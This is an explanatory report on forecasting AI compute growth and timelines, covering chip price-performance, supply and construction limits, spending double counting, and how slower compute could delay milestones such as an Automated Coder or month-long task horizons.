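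Compute for running AI follows yet another path. The Russian article reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit speed. By Epoch AI's index for this kind of work, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, but Rubin is only about 2.2 times as good as the GB300. Morgan Stanley estimates that Rubin's GPUs cost 57% more, and dividing 2.2 by 1.57 gives a gain of about 1.4 times per dollar. These are calculated capacities, and a test with one model, Kimi K3, achieved only about half the predicted output on the GB300. Still, a forecaster who extended the jump from the H200 to the GB300 would badly overestimate the gain from Rubin, so the roadmap is the better guide here.

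#### How long the supply forecast is meant to last

Dean expected growth in chip production to slow after 2027, from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold, because AI chips would be taking up so much of TSMC's capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that growth in total compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips are in limited supply.

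That forecast measures compute by the electricity it needs, which rises from roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. If the 30 gigawatts instead grew 2.2-fold a year for five years, the total would exceed 1,500. The forecast also estimates that lithography machines could physically support 780 to 870 gigawatts if they made only AI chips. A model that keeps the current growth rate permanently would therefore exceed this manufacturing limit within five years. The limit applies to the quantity of chips, not their price, although scarce chips are usually expensive.

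### Counting the same spending twice

A forecaster who takes one number from a compute forecast and another from a spending forecast can easily count the same growth twice. Dean's figures show how. He expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, and his inputs allow two ways of breaking this down:

- By chips, it is 1.35 for efficiency, 1.65 for production and about 1.5 for the company's growing share of the world's supply.
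- By dollars, it is about 2.4 for spending and 1.4 for FLOP per dollar.

Both products come to roughly 3.4, and a timeline model can use either, but mixing their factors is a mistake. If a forecaster multiplies the 2.4-fold growth in spending by the 2.25-fold growth in world compute, mistaking the second number for hardware progress, compute appears to grow 5.4-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, the calculated wait for 5 OOM then falls from 5.0 years to 4.1. This ten-month error is larger than any shift from a roadmap in the table's recent-rates columns.

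A less obvious form of the error is dividing compute by the wrong kind of spending. Dean projected that Microsoft's total AI-related spending would rise from $56 billion in 2024 to $80 billion in 2025, with server spending rising from $32 billion to $56 billion. He expected the computing power it added to triple. Dividing that increase by the growth in total spending suggests that a dollar bought 2.1 times as much computing power as the year before, while dividing by the growth in server spending gives 1.7. The results differ because spending shifted toward servers, and a model that treats this shift as cheaper hardware will count it again when it raises the developer's budget.

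Even a forecaster who avoids these accounting errors may wrongly treat hardware progress as independent of spending. Chipmakers design new generations and sign long contracts for memory because they expect customers to keep spending more. That expectation now depends on outside investors. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle all spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, and that AI companies have sold or priced more than $300 billion in shares during 2026. If investors lost confidence, customers would cut their orders and chipmakers might delay or cancel later generations. A model that lowers spending growth but keeps the roadmap's hardware rate would then be too optimistic.

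Assuming that a fast roadmap rate lasts indefinitely is therefore hardest to defend in long forecasts, where it has the largest effect. In the Bio Anchors-like example, the high rate has to last for 17 years to shorten the wait to 17.2 years. By then the developer's budget has reached its limit. If other buyers faced similar limits, chipmakers would have to sustain the pace of research they began when their sales were doubling every year or two.

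Rapid spending growth can worsen price-performance over a few years. When buyers raise their budgets faster than factories can expand, part of the extra money goes into higher prices. If a developer doubles its spending and chip prices rise by 30%, it gets only about 1.5 times as much compute. Spending growth can have this effect in the late 2020s and still pay for better chips in the 2030s.

A forecaster can guard against both problems by taking spending and prices from the same scenario and checking that spending divided by price roughly matches the number of new chips forecast. Dean's forecast for 2026 has $600 billion of spending and 25 million new H100-equivalents, which works out to $24,000 each, close to the $20,000 he gives as the total cost. If the implied price were far below what buyers pay, the scenario would contain more compute than its spending could buy.

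## What happens to current forecasts if growth in compute slows?

If growth in compute slows around 2028, forecasts for milestones expected before then hardly change, but milestones expected in the 2030s could arrive several years later. The size of the delay depends heavily on whether developing better algorithms requires more compute. The waiting-time formula used so far assumes it doesn't, so it probably understates the effect of a slowdown.

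### Compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, defined as AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model has no separate input for chip prices, and it divides the developer's compute in fixed proportions between training, research experiments and running AI coders.

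Effective compute determines how capable the AI is. Its algorithmic part, software efficiency (S), improves through research:

**yearly gain in S = S^(1 − β) × research taste × experiment throughput**

Research taste is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Experiment throughput combines coding labour with experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, so doubling experiment compute alone raises throughput by at most 57% (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57). Extra coders also help less when compute is scarce. The size of this effect is very uncertain, and the 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2-fold to about 200-fold.

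The AI Futures Project's forecast already assumes that growth in compute and human staff will slow over time. Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027, with about 35% of it going to research experiments. The December 2025 model assumes slower compute growth than Dean did.

The clearest published evidence of how much these assumptions matter comes from comparing the December 2025 model with its predecessor from AI 2027. With central inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff added about one of those five years, and including experiment compute as an input to research added about another.

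Slower compute growth also lengthens the gap between automated coding and superintelligence. In one test of the model, the gap was just over four years when settings delayed the Automated Coder until about January 2040, compared with 2.7 years when it arrived earlier. Two different ways of producing the same delay gave almost the same result, which suggests that slower compute growth in the 2030s was the main cause of the longer gap, though a more gradual automation of coding tasks may have contributed.

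#### The 2026 updates

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August 2026 the project reported slightly shorter timelines again. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, somewhat below the model's figures.

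These changes didn't come from new compute projections, which the group had not updated since December 2025. Halstead now expects higher spending on data centres than it did then, which would point to faster compute growth. The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude any slowdown that governments impose.

The August update offers a way to estimate the effect of slower compute growth, using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2-fold, that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20-fold, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

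The group thinks uplift minus one rises by a roughly fixed factor for each order of magnitude (OOM) of growth in effective compute. If effective compute grew a quarter more slowly, the 21 months would become 28. At the recent rates used earlier, hardware accounts for 14% of the growth in effective compute, so losing all hardware progress would delay the Automated Coder by about three and a half months if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. If algorithms slowed in proportion to compute, the delay would be about eight months (our calculation).

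### Why slower compute can also slow algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use an equation much like Davidson's for chip research to describe how algorithmic progress depends on experiments. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute, then:

**yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up research. If E keeps growing at a constant rate, the growth of A eventually settles at a fixed multiple of it:

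**growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E**

If experiment compute and training compute grow together, this changes the waiting-time formula. Spending and price-performance now count twice, once for the final training run and once for the research behind it:

**growth of effective compute = (1 + λ/β) × (growth of spending + growth of price-performance)**

Here, algorithms supply no growth independent of compute, so hardware's share of total growth equals its share of compute growth. At recent rates, with spending growing 2.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, that share rises from 14% to 27%. If algorithms contribute a threefold gain each year, λ/β works out to about 0.88. Whitfill and a colleague separately estimated about 0.95 for OpenAI.

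| Example and change in hardware (all delays are arithmetic) | Delay if algorithms are independent | Delay if algorithms grow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rates, 5 OOM: price-performance takes a year longer to double | 3 months | 6 months |
| Recent rates, 5 OOM: no hardware progress | 10 months | 1.8 years |
| Bio Anchors-like rates, 8 OOM, with spending limit: doubling time of 3.5 years instead of 2.5 | 4.2 years | 9.1 years |

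Algorithmic progress would slow some time after compute growth does, a lag these results leave out. In the equation above, after compute growth changes, the growth rate of algorithms closes about half of the remaining gap to its new level in one doubling time of experiment compute, divided by λ (derived here, and accurate only near the new level). With λ equal to 1, that takes less than seven months if compute grows 3.55-fold a year and about two years if it grows 1.4-fold. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the lag because they expect it to last only months while compute grows quickly. That is reasonable for a mild slowdown but less so for a severe one.

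The lag matters most for short forecasts. If spending stops growing after four years in the recent-rates example, the wait for 5 OOM lengthens by about seven months when algorithmic progress is unaffected, and by two and a half years when it slows immediately. If algorithmic progress slows only after the lag, with λ set to 1, the wait lengthens by about 15 months (calculated).

#### How strong is the dependence?

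OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments, which it presumably wouldn't have done if people with good ideas could have made the same progress on a few chips. Epoch AI also expects slower compute growth to make new algorithms harder to find, because researchers would have to run fewer or smaller experiments.

AI progress also depends on researchers, and a company short of chips can still hire more of them. When Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to their equation, giving it about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, halving compute growth reduces progress by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still affects the final training run directly and because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation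 group METR, predicts that limits on compute would slow progress only somewhat, and that developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

Evidence from other technologies is mixed on whether progress follows time or investment. One critic of the AI Futures Model argued that progress often follows a straighter line when plotted against time than against investment, citing computer chips as the main example. A check prompted by this argument found that calendar years fitted chip progress up to 2010 slightly better than cumulative investment did. But Nagy and colleagues compared 62 technologies in 2013 and found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two explanations are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. Their predictions differ only when investment departs from its trend, which has not yet happened in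 AI.

AI could eventually make progress less dependent on compute by doing research that needs less of it. With Lifland's inputs, 38% of the AI Futures Model's simulations reach a point where better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility, often called a software-only singularity, by assuming that compute is always the bottleneck. Their forecast therefore applies only until such a feedback loop begins.

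### How much longer until AI can do a month's work?

METR measures AI progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a fairly steady rate from 2018 to 2025. If horizons depend only on effective compute, and algorithms depend on experiment compute as described above, then Whitfill and colleagues show that:

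**future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)**

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of horizons.

The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that compute then keeps growing at its 2029–30 rate. It converts dollars to FLOP by assuming that price-performance improves as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown comes entirely from slower growth in spending, so slower hardware progress would make the delays longer.

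With this slowdown, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-week horizon arrives about two years later than it would have otherwise. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years, because AI reaches a given task length at 80% reliability after it does at 50%, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower compute growth.

#### Testing the model

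Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share essentially the same training algorithms. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

A single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. Adjusting for models trained with an inefficient balance of data and parameters raised this to 95%. The horizons were rough because most were estimated from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

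The largest models fell slightly below the trend line, which could mean that extra compute improves performance less as models grow. Allowing for this increases the forecast delay in reaching the one-week horizon from two years to seven, so the published delays could be too short.

The test can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, because it holds algorithms fixed. Historical data can't show this either, because any two quantities that grow at steady exponential rates are proportional on a logarithmic scale, whether or not one causes the other. The forecast therefore assumes that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, and the evidence for that is indirect.

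Using the same method, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. That is close to the rate of 3 times a year in the recent-rates example, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year.

The dates also need updating because more recent data suggest that horizons now double about every four months. METR measured a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and a one-month horizon is about eight doublings longer. Extrapolating from o1, AI would reach a one-month horizon in late 2029 at seven months per doubling, but in about August 2027 at four months. The August 2027 date is before the assumed slowdown begins, so most of the four-year delay at 50% reliability would disappear. Milestones that require higher reliability or longer tasks could still fall within the slowdown.

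### Delays from construction

A developer willing to spend much more on compute may still have to wait for someone to build it. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimate how the time from planning an AI project to deploying its model grows with the size of the investment.

| Investment in compute | Main obstacle | Lead time |
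|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Edelman and Ho think this slows investment because nobody knows how profitable the next generation of AI will be. Investors therefore prefer to fund one step and see what the resulting products earn before funding the next, and longer steps make them wait longer for that information. GATE has no such delays, which helps explain why the optimal immediate investment in AI under the model is $25 trillion, a result Edelman and Ho call dubious.

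Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but they expect growing lead times to delay it to about 2035. The gap between $15 billion and $1 trillion is only 1.8 orders of magnitude, so one extra year per tenfold increase would add less than two years. The five-year delay seems to arise because lead times accumulate. If each year of planned growth takes longer by all the lead time added so far, the extra time works out to about 4.9 years.

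The result is therefore sensitive to the estimate of lead times. Edelman and Ho say that a tenfold increase might add only four months to lead times, in which case the same calculation gives a delay of about 1.6 years. Builders can sometimes move much faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Companies can also apply for permits before they have funding, and better predictions of AI's economic value would let investors commit earlier.

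A slowdown would affect a developer's total compute before it affected training runs. Edelman and Ho expect that developers could keep increasing training compute 5-fold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. But this would leave fewer chips for experiments, so algorithmic progress might slow before growth in training compute does.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more optimistic about the rest of the decade. It argues that current trends in investment, hardware and energy can continue to 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. Spending on AI data centres has shown no sign of slowing so far, and has run well above Dean's forecast in 2026.

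### When spending stops growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) argues that investors won't keep increasing training budgets at the current rate unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. He estimates that the computing power of a frontier training system grows about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. The cost of such a system was rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks $140 billion is just about plausible but $770 billion probably isn't without much more capable AI.

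Once spending stops growing, training systems can grow only as computation gets cheaper. Nesov uses a price-performance trend of 1.4-fold a year, which makes growth in compute almost four times slower in orders of magnitude per year. Training systems grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take until about 2050.

The same increase in compute may also achieve less than it did in the 2020s, because developers are running out of text to train on. Nesov calculates that an efficient training run in 2028 could need 1,400 trillion tokens, while developers recently reported datasets of about 40 trillion.

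#### Replies to the argument

One reader agreed that compute growth would slow but expected AI progress to slow only after a delay. The reader thought that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use their largest systems. The reader also guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. These estimates support including a lag in the equation above.

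The same reader expected price-performance to improve unusually quickly until 2030, as chip companies' research paid off and Nvidia's profit margins shrank. Nesov replied that removing margins could cut the total cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. If the cut came before 2030, it would make the later slowdown look sharper.

Another participant looked at chip supply instead of budgets and estimated that the area of chips produced would grow 1.3-fold a year and their efficiency 1.2-fold, for total growth of about 1.56-fold. Nesov then allowed for the largest companies becoming richer, with spending growing 1.1-fold a year alongside the 1.4-fold gain in price-performance. This gives almost the same total growth and brings the date forward from 2050 to 2045. Both still expected growth to be about three times slower than in 2022–2028,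 but only if AI makes no transformative advance before then.

Another objection was that the 1.4-fold trend may depend on spending. If chip sales stop growing, chipmakers' research budgets will probably stop growing too, and one reader thought price-performance gains might then fall almost to zero. Nesov answered that chip research takes many years to produce results, so spending in the 2020s could support progress into the 2030s.

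Davidson's research equation gives a result between these views, with progress slowing considerably but not stopping. With his central inputs, price-performance doubles about every 3 years before AI attracts large research budgets. If yearly research spending then stays flat, the cumulative total grows by a smaller percentage each year, and the doubling time lengthens to 4.3 years after one decade and 5.6 years after two (our calculation).

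### Comparing the delays

| Forecast | Event | Source of the slowdown | Original date | Date with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | AI completes one-month tasks, 50% reliability | Spending | 2029 | 2033 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | AI completes one-month tasks, 80% reliability | Spending | – | 7 years later |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI has a trillion-dollar cluster | Construction time | About 2030 | About 2035 |
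| Nesov | Training systems grow 2,000-fold after 2028 | Spending | 2034 (arithmetic) | 2045–2050 |
| Recent-rates example, algorithms proportional to compute | Effective compute grows by 5 OOM from 2025 | Price | Late 2029 (arithmetic) | Late 2031 (arithmetic) |

Adding these delays together would count part of the slowdown more than once. For example, OpenAI's spending forecasts may already allow for construction times, and investors may stop raising budgets partly because the next data centre takes too long to build. The trillion-dollar cluster and the 2,000-fold increase are compute milestones, so better algorithms could bring advanced AI before either is reached.

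None of the published forecasts in the table changes the rate at which computation gets cheaper. That rate matters much more once spending stops growing, because better hardware then accounts for a larger share of the remaining growth in compute. The 2,000-fold increase in Nesov's original scenario is about 11 doublings, so each extra year in the doubling time of price-performance adds about 11 years to his timeline. Applying the roadmap-based rates calculated earlier would move his 2050 date to about 2043 in the high case, 2054 in the central case and 2088 in the low case.
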